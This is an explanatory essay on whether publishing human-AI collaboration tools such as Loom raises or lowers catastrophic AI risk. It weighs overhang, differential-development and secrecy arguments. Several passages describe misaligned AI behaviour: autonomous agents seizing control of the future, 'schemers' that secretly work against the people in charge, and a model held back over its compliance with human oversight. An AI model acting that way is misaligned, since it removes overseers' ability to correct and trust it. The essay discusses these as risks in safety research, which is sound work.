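# Whether releasing tools that augment human-AI collaboration raises or lowers risk

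## What these tools are and how the question arose

A human-AI collaboration tool is software that helps a person steer, question or combine the output of an AI model. It changes only the interface, not the model. The interface here means everything between the person and the model: the screen, the prompts, any stored memory, and the code that sends input to the model and handles its output. Some builders of these tools believe that a good interface lets a person get far more out of a model than an ordinary chat window does. If they are right, they have to decide whether to publish the tool, lend it to a few people or keep it to themselves. The choice matters to people who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI, because a tool that speeds up work on AI safety may equally speed up work on making AI more powerful.

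The standard example is Loom, a program for writing with language models. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because each pick is random, the same opening can lead to many continuations. A chat window shows one of them, while Loom keeps as many as the user asks for and displays them as a tree with the opening at the root.

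Suppose a researcher types the first paragraph of an argument and presses a key to have an AI write eight continuations. She discards those that go off topic, fixes half a sentence in the best one and generates again from there. After twenty steps, this line of text stops being productive, so she returns to an earlier point and follows a different continuation.

Janus, the pseudonymous researcher who built Loom, described working this way in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), a post by janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Janus would generate anywhere from under five to about a hundred continuations, pick one, and branch again, usually within a paragraph. Janus typed very little and controlled the text mostly by picking. Picking one of eight continuations conveys at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), but repeated picks can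 be enough to steer the text, since ten in a row select one path from 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Each chosen passage also becomes part of the input for the next. Pruning the tree therefore shapes what the model goes on to produce even if the user types nothing more, as ukc10014, Jozdien and Dupuis point out in *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a beginner's guide to the method.

How much a person steers the model depends on the interface's design. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described a branching interface of this kind for GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. They advised against forking the text at fixed intervals, because at many points the model gives one token a probability above 99% and any alternative leads to nonsense. One remedy they described is to sample distinct tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, so that the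 text forks where several next words are plausible. They also found that an interface that made generating easy and editing hard encouraged users to become passive and rely almost entirely on the model's text. The evidence was slight, as only five test users wrote stories, three of whom reported a new sense of creative freedom.

Autonomous agents, AI systems that choose their own steps towards a goal with little human help, are at the opposite end of the scale from Loom. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are a current example. According to *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the first instruction and can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Users can make a dot ask before it takes certain actions. A Loom user makes a decision at every paragraph and a chat user at every reply, but a dot's user may make very few after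 the first instruction.

### Cyborgism and human steering

Dupuis and janus wrote their post in response to a plan OpenAI had recently published. Under that plan, AI research assistants would take over more and more of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and humans would mostly oversee them. Dupuis and janus also wanted to speed up alignment research but thought this approach was dangerous. They took the name for their alternative from Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company where several people had helped develop the idea.

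*Cyborgism* starts its argument from base models, which are language models that have been trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text but not yet trained to be helpful or polite. It classes such a model as a simulator, a system that predicts how some state will develop, draws a sample from that prediction, and repeats from the new state. The model continues whatever text it is given, whether a lecture or a quarrel, and has no goal of its own that the text must serve.

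That makes a base model a poor assistant. It drifts off task, loses track of long documents, and produces output that varies widely from one run to the next. It also doesn't know its present situation, even the date, unless the prompt supplies it. Developers treat these traits as faults and train them away. Dupuis and janus thought the same traits kept a base model from being an autonomous agent, and they expected powerful autonomous agents to take control of the future from humanity by default. Each fix would bring that outcome closer. It would also leave little time to benefit from the result, since an agent good enough to transform alignment research would already be close to one that could threaten everybody. They extended the objection to systems that only answer questions or only follow orders, because those need nearly all the abilities an autonomous agent needs.

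So they proposed to leave those parts out of the model and have a person supply them. The faults then start to look useful, because a researcher who reads fifty continuations and keeps one cares about the best and gains from variety, while a company selling a chatbot to millions has to worry about its worst answers. The model contributes breadth and speed, and the person contributes the goal. In their definition of a cyborg, only human preferences coordinate the thinking, and "the human is the only one steering". They insisted on this because, in their view, an AI system with its own preferences would influence the course of the work from inside a neural network, where nobody can easily see what those preferences are.

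The word "only" is the weak spot, because a person who picks from eight continuations is choosing within a range the model has set. The passivity Reynolds and McDonell noticed also shows how easily a person can slip from choosing into going along with the model. In a reply to a comment on the post, Dupuis agreed that being able to tell whether a person keeps control is critical. The post offered no formal test for this, but listed developing one among its research tasks.

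Janus reported using GPT-3 to try out new framings of the alignment problem, turn outlines into drafts, criticise ideas in dialogue with simulated researchers, and generate imaginary comment sections for unpublished posts. The two authors hoped that better tools, and researchers trained to use them, would make possible kinds of thinking that neither people nor models manage alone. Janus said GPT-3 was too weak to have been of massive direct help, and that the gains so far were indirect, chiefly a feel for how language models behave. *The Compleat Cybornaut* judged that technical alignment research can probably tolerate little drift in a model's output, because one false claim can spoil everything that follows. It saw more promise in literature reviews and writing up results. It also warned that the person might become a bottleneck, leaving the pair well behind an agent working alone. In 2023,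 the case for these tools therefore rested on reports from a few heavy users and on hopes for models that did not yet exist.

### The question of release

Four terms recur in the dispute over whether to release such tools.

- Safety research is work meant to make advanced AI safe, and alignment research is part of it. Example: tracing how a neural network arrives at its answers, so that people can check the reasoning.
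- Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful. Example: training a model to stay on task through a job that lasts many hours.
- Dual-use describes a tool that is useful to both. Example: software for comparing twenty versions of an argument about alignment also serves for comparing twenty plans for training a stronger model.
- Capability overhang is ability that existing models already have but that people are not yet drawing out. Example: models reason better when the prompt leads them to write out their steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Janus wrote about it in 2020, and wide recognition came two years later.

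The line between safety and capabilities research is blurry. *Cyborgism* says in a footnote that the distinction comes down to whether the work shortens the time left to solve alignment, and that this is hard to predict. The post also concedes that its own tools would probably be dual-use.

In 2024 a LessWrong post, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, considered the problem from the perspective of someone with a working program on their own computer. Its author had built a tool for reading and writing with an AI model. The user puts text into movable blocks instead of typing prompts into a chat window, and code that the user can rewrite assembles chosen blocks into a message for the model. Other code handles the reply as it streams in, and can act again once the reply is complete. For example, the author might ask the model to break a long document into titled passages in a fixed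 data format, which the program would turn into blocks to browse instead of one long summary.

In the draft, the author used reducing existential risk as the only criterion for deciding whether to publish the tool. The author reasoned that if tools of this kind lower that risk, people should develop and share them as widely and as early as possible. Otherwise, the author could skip the work of testing, documenting and largely rewriting the code for strangers. Money was also a consideration, because asking for donations meant having something to show. The author leaned towards openness, mainly because a visible tool would reveal what existing models can already do, but still phrased the draft's title as a question.

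A builder can do at least four things with a tool, and Loom and related tools include an example of each. "Publish or not" is therefore too coarse a description of the choice.

The first stage is building a tool for personal use. Before Loom, janus built a web app that controlled many sessions of AI Dungeon, a text game that was then the only public way to reach GPT-3. The app showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. At this stage, the builder may share text written with the tool's help but does not share the tool itself.

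Demonstrating a tool shares the idea but not the program. Reynolds and McDonell published screenshots, a list of features and a rule for when to branch, which is probably enough for a competent programmer to make something similar. They shared the program itself with five test users, whose identities they knew. A company can do this on a larger scale by keeping ownership of the program, as Conjecture did with Bonsai, a successor to Loom.

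Publishing a tool makes it available to anyone, but how easily people can use it varies. Loom's code is free to download from the code-hosting site GitHub, where socketteer, in *loom*, describes it as unstable and poorly documented. Newcomers have to set up a programming environment and connect the program to a model before they can use it. In May 2023, celeste released an easier version, *Loom* (2023), as an add-on for a note-taking program. It has been downloaded about 6,300 times.

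### From hobbyists' programs to mass products

That figure is typical of a hobby, which this was in 2023, when a small circle of enthusiasts worked with base models through programs they had written themselves. The interfaces most people use to get work done with AI in late 2026 are commercial products that operate on a much larger scale.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 1.6 million users in March 2026 (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). By June it had more than 5 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of those were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as the developers, and research and data analysis were among their fastest-growing uses. In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*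 (2026) put the total at 10 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new product that carries out multi-step office tasks. By the end of September the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Because the later counts include ChatGPT Work, the series exaggerates the growth of Codex itself. Still, the two products have more than five thousand times as many users in a week as celeste's add-on has ever had downloads.

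Most of this growth has been in the kind of system that Dupuis and janus argued against. In December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes the agents as always on and able to act without a prompt. They watch a user's email and calendar for changes the user may have missed, and can sign in to websites with the user's permission. The makers of such systems still worry about keeping them under human control. Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched dots in September, it held back a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests had raised concerns about its transparency, handling of permissions and compliance with human oversight.

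OpenAI has also published some of the software that makes these agents work. Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the part of the interface that lets the model use tools and take many steps. At the September event, the company released the source code of the harness behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots, one of 25 announcements in ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). In 2023, a builder deciding whether to release an unusually good interface could imagine that keeping it private would keep something powerful out of circulation. By late 2026, anyone can download the harness of a leading agent, and tools that leave each choice to the user are the scarcer kind.

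## The case for releasing them openly

People who favour open release don't usually deny that a good interface helps everyone who works with AI, including those trying to build more powerful systems. They argue that today's models already have the abilities these tools bring out, and that people will eventually discover them. They would rather this happened early and in public, while there is still time to react, than late and all at once.

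### Showing what models can already do

*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* argues that people tend to judge an AI model by the interfaces they know, so they underrate it if a better interface would get far more out of it. Public discussion then falls behind what the technology can do, which the draft calls discourse lag. The lag matters because so much work on AI risk consists of talking to other people: influencing policy, raising money, telling engineers that their technology is dangerous, and getting institutions to cooperate. All of that is harder with someone who thinks AI is weaker than it is. The draft argues that an open tool would let people see the ability for themselves, so that discussion catches up and policy, funding and cooperation improve.

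The author puts the lag into a formula:

lag = model capability × (amplification by the best interface − amplification by the current one)

Amplification is the factor by which an interface multiplies what a person gets from the model. Suppose a model has a capability of 10, the best possible interface would triple it, and the interface in common use multiplies it by 1.2. The lag is then 10 × (3 − 1.2) = 18, because people see 12 when they could see 30. If someone publishes a tool with an amplification of 2 and people come to judge the model by it, the lag falls to 10. If interfaces stay as they are and the next model has a capability of 20, the lag doubles to 36. On this account, keeping a good interface private adds more to the lag as models become more capable.

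The lag is a gap in ability, measured in points rather than time. Converting its 18 points into a delay requires knowing how fast visible ability is growing. At 6 points a year, discussion would be three years behind, and at 36 points a year, six months. The author measured none of these quantities and asserted without argument that good interfaces add a huge amount.

The formula also assumes that people's opinion of AI depends on the interface in common use. A program installed by a few thousand enthusiasts changes what they think of AI, but probably does little to change a legislator's opinion. To get the benefit, a builder would have to make sure that many people use the tool, or at least watch someone else use it. Even then the benefit could fail to appear, because a person who learns how much AI can do may decide to invest in it instead of becoming more careful.

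The author considers only existential risk, and so isn't concerned about ordinary misuse. If someone uses the tool to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules), that might even help, because the public would learn of the danger.

Keeping quiet about the ability would only delay its discovery. The author compares the overhang to a dam waiting to burst. Silence would prevent that only if just one person could ever design a really good interface, and the author didn't claim to be that person. Sooner or later somebody else, or an early superintelligence, will build one. Humanity would then face a level of power it hadn't known about and had never had the chance to coordinate against, and the first people to hold that power might not be responsible.

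In the comments under the draft, the author conceded that such tools add to the excitement about AI and so leave less time before dangerous systems arrive. The author argued, though, that losing time is bad partly because it leaves less time to persuade people and build institutions, and that a smaller lag makes this work more effective. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a release cut the time left from ten years to nine but made each year of persuasion 20% more effective. Those nine years would accomplish as much as 10.8 years without the release. If each year were only 5% more effective, they would accomplish 9.45 years' worth, and the release would be a loss. The author also hoped that people who saw a good tool of this kind would build more like it instead of more of the opaque systems that large companies produce.

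### Trading time now for time later

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a more quantitative argument in 2023. He had encouraged the founding of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of the agents it used. Christiano thought it should eventually share the test tasks, the results, frank accounts of what agents do well and badly, and whatever details of agent design are hard to separate from the results.

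Part of his case concerns overhang. If companies spend billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on the agents built from them, cheap improvements to agents will accumulate, and people will make them all in a rush once agents attract more money. Making some of these improvements now speeds up progress in the short term, but it leaves fewer easy gains, so later progress is slower than it would have been.

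Suppose a day of preparation now is worth 1. A release that speeds AI up by one day loses that day, but progress later slows and gives back c days, each worth w times as much as a day now, so the net gain is cw − 1. Christiano guessed that c was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put w at about 2 for technical work, and much higher in many cases, because he expected more researchers to work on safety as the danger became concrete, and to have systems to study that resembled the ones they feared.

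| Days given back (c) | Worth of a later day (w) | Net gain (cw − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 |

His own guesses give exactly zero, and he described himself as ambivalent about whether speeding up agents was good or bad. The break-even point is c = 1/w, so the answer depends heavily on w, or how much better later days are. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. Two doublings would make w equal to 4, as in the last row, and c would then need to exceed only 0.25.

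Christiano thought the larger benefit was a better understanding of what AI can do. Developers who underrate their own systems spend too little on security. They may also rely on a precaution that has already failed, for example by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. He believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and offered a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the speed-up it causes.

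He thought those costs were small, partly because the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, trained staff and money, so extra enthusiasm added little. They also knew the models well from daily use, so they learned less from published results than outsiders did. By contrast, he thought policy depended on clarity and consensus, which public information can supply. He acknowledged that the ratio of 5 to 10 still rests on judgment.

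Christiano was writing about information, so his argument applies only partly to tools. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good for safety, partly because he expected them to keep working in steps that people can read. But he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a safety strategy, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. His argument therefore supports demonstrating a tool more clearly than publishing its code. A recorded session and some measured results would provide most of the information about what a model can do. Publishing the code would add some evidence, because sceptics could try the tool, but it would also speed up development considerably.

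### Whether the argument proves too much

The argument for using up an overhang might also seem to justify training the largest possible model immediately. Some people did argue this about hardware, hoping that if the smartest AI systems always needed nearly all the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of very fast ones. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence, calls racing ahead for this reason suicidal because alignment is too far from solved.

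Christiano wrote that if researchers avoided a training method based on human ratings, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would later come faster. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, replies that early progress compounds, so a small push now can bring the first lethal system much closer. It adds that if every alignment researcher excused a small push this way, the pushes would soon add up.

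Christiano's arithmetic contains a partial answer. If everything that drives AI forward (chips, algorithms, investment, the training of engineers) moved ahead by one day, the whole future would arrive a day early and no time would come back. So c must average zero across all the inputs, and it can be positive for some only if it is negative for others. Christiano put c above zero for neglected areas, because they can expand quickly once people notice them, and well below zero for increases in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. With c at −0.5 and w at 2, the net is −2. The same formula can therefore favour a neglected interface and count heavily against a rush to make more and better chips. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because Christiano also thought the overhang argument applied to some extent to most AI investment in 2023.

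*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 post about proposals to pause the training of large models, raises a different difficulty. The direct effect of slowing down is more time, and the post argues that anyone who thinks an indirect effect outweighs this should have to show why. It also argues that AI would be unlikely to catch up quickly after a pause, because companies would have spent less on chips, research and supporting software in the meantime, and fewer people would have entered the field. For a pause to leave safety researchers worse off, AI would have to make up the lost ground in months, or about a year at most.

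Yet the post allows that a sudden jump would be less surprising if only one input had slowed while the rest continued to grow. Keeping an interface private is much closer to that case, because chips, models and investment all continue to grow, and a competent team could write the software fairly quickly once it knew what to build. That makes a high value of c plausible for interfaces even if the post is right about pauses. It also makes the decision to release matter less, because if others would build the tool within months, releasing it brings its benefits and harms forward by only those months.

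How neglected a tool is therefore matters more than whether it counts as an interface. In 2023, harnesses for agents were a sideline. By late 2026 they support products with tens of millions of weekly users, and one more improvement to them probably does little or nothing to slow later progress. Tools that leave each choice to the user have attracted far less money, so the overhang argument fits them better.

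The other number in the formula, w, may also have fallen. Christiano's w was high because the most valuable days lay ahead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes AI companies as starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. If that means the critical period has begun, a day next year may be worth no more than a day now. With w at 1, even the top of Christiano's range for c gives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The argument for openness would then have to rest on what the public learns, not on time given back.

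### Getting protective tools first

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers the order in which particular AI abilities arrive, whereas Christiano's arithmetic considers only how fast AI progresses overall. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants people to speed up applications that reduce risk, such as forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification and safety research. This is a form of differential development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technology relative to risk-increasing technology.

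A small speed-up can matter a great deal if it means a defence is ready before the threat. Suppose AI will be able to help someone make a new pandemic virus in 12 months, and a screening system that would catch the attempt will be ready in 14, leaving the world exposed for two months. If a tool brings the screening forward by three months, it will be ready a month before the threat. But if the tool also brings the threat forward by two months, the threat arrives in month 10 and the screening in month 11, so the world is still exposed for a month. For the defence to be ready first, the tool has to speed it up more than it speeds up the threat, and the difference has to be greater than the original gap, which here is two months.

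Forethought recommends building interfaces to speed up AI applications, alongside specialised data, ways of grading performance, better scaffolding and a larger share of computing power. For some applications, the model isn't the main obstacle. A forecasting system may be accurate enough to help a minister but go unused because it takes an engineer to run it. If a good interface already exists, people can use a new ability as soon as models have it. Forethought expects that such efforts could speed up an application by weeks or months where the market rewards it well, and perhaps by years where it doesn't.

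A builder can also follow this advice without anyone else's cooperation. Delaying a harmful technology usually requires many people to agree, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that if one investor or developer holds back, another can step in. Speeding up a useful technology takes only one group and makes fewer enemies. This appeals to someone with a finished program on their own computer, but a builder who mistakes a harmful program for a useful one can publish it just as easily.

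The appendices also address the worry that any such work brings dangerous AI closer. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for applications peripheral to AI development, such as automated negotiation. A successful product adds to hype and investment, which speeds AI up, but it also draws talented people away from core AI work, which slows it down. Automated research is different because methods that work in one field may help to automate another. In that case, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later. It treats the lost time as a real drawback but gives no figure for either side.

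That distinction is a problem for general-purpose collaboration tools. A treaty-verification system is clearly peripheral, but a program like Loom, or the movable blocks of the 2024 draft, can help with nearly any work that involves reading and writing. The builder of such a tool can't claim the exemption for peripheral applications and has to make the comparison. Narrowing the tool would help. If the same blocks came with templates for checking the claims in a policy paper, they would still be useful to an AI company, but they would disproportionately benefit the people Forethought has in mind.

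Forethought also warns that such work may not last. The market may produce the same application a year later, or a new model may make the software around the old one obsolete. Forethought still sees value in a short-lived lead if it comes at a critical moment, or if early use produces something lasting, such as good data.

Forethought's later work describes the tools more concretely. The ideas in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) include software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, a search box that answers with an expert forecaster's probabilities, and a system that quickly finds where a large group agrees and disagrees. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds AI intermediaries secure enough that negotiators could trust them with information too sensitive to show each other. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that a small clique could use coordination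 tools to gain power over everyone else.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains why builders' efforts may count for more than they used to. Two years ago, model quality was the main limit on tools that help people find out what is true. Now many useful ones could run on existing models, but nobody has put in the work to build them. Forethought expects this to change as AI takes over more software development. Anyone with enough computing power will then be able to produce strong tools quickly, and careful builders will lose the advantage their skill and judgment now give them.

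The same article contains an argument for openness that doesn't depend on overhang. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. An early program can become entrenched even if it is mediocre, or if its owner has slanted it to serve an agenda. Suppose millions of people come to rely on one product to tell them which news reports are accurate. If the product also rates its rivals as unreliable, few users will find out that a better one exists. Forethought proposes supporting tools that outsiders can audit, by inspecting how they work and measuring how they behave. An owner could admit auditors without publishing anything, but for an individual or a small group, publishing the source code is easier.

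### Keeping people in AI research

Another argument compares collaboration with the autonomous AI research that may replace it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, distinguish two ways for AI to improve. In self-improvement, people build a system that then does its own research without them. In co-improvement, people and AI do the research together, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing the results, and each is supposed to make the other more capable. Weston and Foerster think co-improvement is faster and safer.

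Weston and Foerster expect human-AI collaboration on research to be faster than autonomous AI research because people and AI are still good at different things. They also think it is safer, because a person who takes part in every round can see where the research is heading and redirect it. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need, and it might go through many rounds before anyone noticed. They also think that many present harms come from models that aren't capable enough. For example, they think jailbreaks work because the model doesn't understand that the user is tricking it.

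Dupuis and janus wanted human steering to avoid building powerful autonomous systems. Weston and Foerster want it partly to reach superintelligence sooner, which will make anyone who thinks time is short uncomfortable, and they expect the result to be able to improve itself. They also propose training models to collaborate, not just changing the interface. Their argument favours a collaboration tool to the extent that people use it instead of full automation. If a company uses the tool and automates its research anyway, the release has sped up AI development and done little to make it safer.

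Weston's team later tested how much people still contribute. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that measure what AI systems can do. The agent wrote ten tasks, tested other AI systems on them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds, with AI judges checking that they were valid and solvable. In some runs a person gave the agent one sentence saying what to test, while in others a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material.

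The aim was a benchmark that is hard but fair, so a low score is a good sign. Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in the revisions, scored 98.0 on the benchmark the agent revised alone, so that benchmark was nearly useless. On a benchmark about whether a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, it scored 83.1 when a human had given the agent one sentence of direction and 65.9 when the direction was detailed. On another, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

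Detailed human direction clearly helped, at least on these tasks. However, the unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so the gap between 98.0 and the other scores reflects both direction and topic. The comparison within each benchmark is cleaner, although the detailed version had better sources as well as better instructions. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve. The experiment also supports the claim about speed more than the one about safety. Hard benchmarks give developers new targets to train towards, so the more successful the collaboration was, the more it helped capabilities research.

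Weston and Foerster are less absolute about openness than the 2024 draft. They want researchers to publish reproducible results that others can build on, and they suspect that some companies cite misuse when their real concern is competition. But they settle on "managed openness", which allows restrictions needed to prevent harm to society, and they expect the limits to need continuing discussion as AI becomes more capable.

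## The case for keeping them back

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued against open release in the comments under *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*. Leake wasn't sure, but thought publicity about AI does more harm by inspiring people to build it than good by frightening them. Leake reasoned that one strong enough builder could kill everyone, while the frightened people would have to stop every such builder.

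Leake also thought that if nobody advertises how powerful AI is, the people who realise it tend to be those who think hard about it, and they are more likely to see why they shouldn't build something dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people would work it out for themselves, 30 of them careful, and that publicity raises the total to 10,000, 500 of them careful. The number of careless people then rises from 70 to 9,500. If each of them has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from this group rises from 0.07% to about 9%.

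The example leaves out companies that are already building powerful AI. If they pose a 20% risk, publicity takes the total to about 27%. If the extra careful people could then halve the total through laws and persuasion, it would fall to about 14%, and the publicity would have been worthwhile. But Leake expected them to find it very hard to stop everyone else.

Leake argued that making collaboration tools, insights about AI or chat assistants widely available helps people who are building dangerous AI more than people who are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Leake's biggest criticism of OpenAI was that it had turned its GPT models into mass-market products and set off a public frenzy. If the company had kept them internal, there might have been more time to solve alignment.

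The draft's author replied that a collaboration tool isn't a dangerous AI system, since it leaves the model unchanged. Leake answered that the worry covers anything that could help somebody build powerful AI that doesn't share human aims. The author also objected that people would discover the overhang eventually. Leake agreed, but thought the world would be in much more danger by then, so any rescue has to come earlier. In Leake's view, releasing tools brings that danger sooner, so containing them leaves more time for a rescue. Leake didn't address Christiano's argument that faster progress now can mean slower progress later.

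The author conceded that an overhang coming to light could itself be a bad and preventable event, and that good tools encourage experiments, which can lead to unpredictable advances. The author's example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. People discovered chain-of-thought prompting by playing with language models, and roughly four years later OpenAI trained o1 to reason this way.

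That is good evidence that a trick for getting more out of a model can become part of the next one, but weaker evidence that keeping quiet would have helped. According to *Cyborgism*, janus wasn't the only heavy user of GPT-3 who knew about the technique early, so one person's silence would probably have made little difference.

The author called Leake's claim about who benefits more a crux, and wanted to study how each kind of research is done before judging it. Their intuition was that publishing would be justified only if the balance favoured alignment overwhelmingly, not just slightly. Few general-purpose tools could meet that standard. The author later reported that the question was too difficult to think about and was getting in the way of other work.

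### How the cyborgism plan could backfire

Dupuis and janus described three ways their own plan could fail, the first being that the tools might not help much. Most of the evidence for them was anecdotal, and builders who lost touch with their users could spend years on useless software. Even a tool that worked might only speed up what alignment researchers already did, which they thought would have limited value. Such a tool could therefore do little for alignment while still saving capabilities researchers a lot of time.

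The second danger was that the work would improve AI capabilities directly. Dupuis and janus wanted models to become more useful without becoming more like agents, as Wikipedia does when its articles improve. They found it hard to think of many other examples, and used a missile to explain why. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or aiming system, but can't predict every gust of wind. Beyond a certain point, the missile needs an onboard computer that steers it towards the target. Each such step makes the missile more useful and moves some of the steering from the person to the machine.

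The same temptation exists with writing tools. Loom could record each time a user picks one continuation out of eight, and a few million such records would be good data for training a model to do the picking. *Cyborgism* warns that it will always be tempting to collect data on how humans steer models and use it to automate the steering, and that without great care the project would become ordinary capabilities research. The growth of autonomous agents since then shows how strong the demand for automation is, although companies would probably have built them without Loom.

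The third danger was that capabilities researchers would adopt the tools. Dupuis and janus called this the "weakest link" and worried about it most. But they thought a tool for careful reading and writing might help alignment more than capabilities, because alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relies on experiments and quick feedback.

They didn't rely on that difference, however. In their view, capabilities research mostly advances when somebody tries something and it happens to work, with little understanding of why. People who have made that much progress without thinking very clearly might benefit a great deal from a tool that improves their thinking. The post suggests soft barriers to keep the tools within the alignment community, and says its authors must be willing to shut down the project if the risk becomes too great.

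### Why a small contribution can still matter

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, considered it legitimate in *Take 2* (2022) to build tools for alignment research, and thought that better autocomplete, literature search and coding assistants could transform intellectual work. But many other people want such tools too, so advancing them makes them available sooner for everybody, even if the builder never shares the underlying model.

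Steiner acknowledged that the most popular tools might help people make philosophical progress, but thought it far more likely that they would favour engineering over philosophy, making everything happen faster and harder to react to. Steiner gave no data for this opinion. The later success of Codex fits it fairly well, since its users were still mostly software developers in June 2026.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner argued that one more tool from one alignment researcher could affect when dangerous systems arrive, even though hundreds of thousands of people work on AI. Steiner estimated that perhaps 300,000 people were working on AI at the time and 300 on alignment, but a major machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, the ability of a model to cope with unusual inputs. One more good paper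 on robustness would add about a fiftieth to that year's work on the subject.

Most of those papers dealt with present-day products. Alignment researchers choose problems with much more powerful systems in mind, so their results are more relevant to both controlling and building such systems. Steiner guessed that this shrinks the effective crowd to about ten. The numbers are rough and concern research papers, but the reasoning also applies to software. In 2023, very few people were building unusual interfaces for language models.

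That is a problem for the case for openness, because the neglected tools that best fit Christiano's overhang argument are also the ones where a single builder can speed things up most. Whether a neglected tool is a good candidate for release therefore depends on how much of the lost time is recovered. For a tool much like a dozen others, both effects are small.

Steiner didn't favour secrecy in general. The follow-up compares research to a game in which players unlock technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach. Some later technologies are safe forms of superintelligence and others are disastrous, and the aim is for a safe one to come first. Whether a step is good depends on what it leads to and what the other players will do. Doing nothing is a poor strategy unless every route to a safe technology goes through a disaster first. Steiner also thought that hoarded secrets quickly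 lose their value, and saw only niche uses for unpublished research.

A tool can also speed up AI development even if no capabilities researcher uses it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work can do this. If the work makes a model more useful, customers pay more for it, and the developer has more to spend on the next one. A collaboration tool that sends its users' requests to a commercial model has the same effect on a small scale. The work may also contain a technical idea that others can use. For instance, one team credited research into the inner workings of neural networks with inspiring a design that lets a model handle longer texts. Discussing the dangers of AI can also make people want to build it.

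Guest and colleagues were less worried than Steiner about stray technical ideas, because so many people are already looking for ways to make AI more capable. They were confident that institutions could manage these problems well enough that supporting alignment work would remain highly beneficial. But they were advising governments and foundations, which can hire experts to criticise a project before funding it, while a lone builder has to arrange that criticism or do without it.

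### Whether the two fields need the same things

By 2026 a related dispute had begun over the models themselves. Some researchers wanted to speed up development of the particular abilities that would make AI good at safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out one version of this proposal in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They were planning for a case in which an AI company is short of time and human researchers can't finish the safety work themselves. The company might then have to hand nearly all of that work to AI systems, including making the next generation safe.

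Such systems would have to be good at messy conceptual work, where nobody can easily check the answer. Greenblatt and Stastny would prefer to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to supervise and less likely to be schemers, which secretly work against the people in charge. It would therefore help if conceptual skill arrived early, before AI became more dangerous in other ways. They guessed that if the handover started well, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors. They also said that a rushed handover carries huge risks and that buying more time would be "highly preferable".

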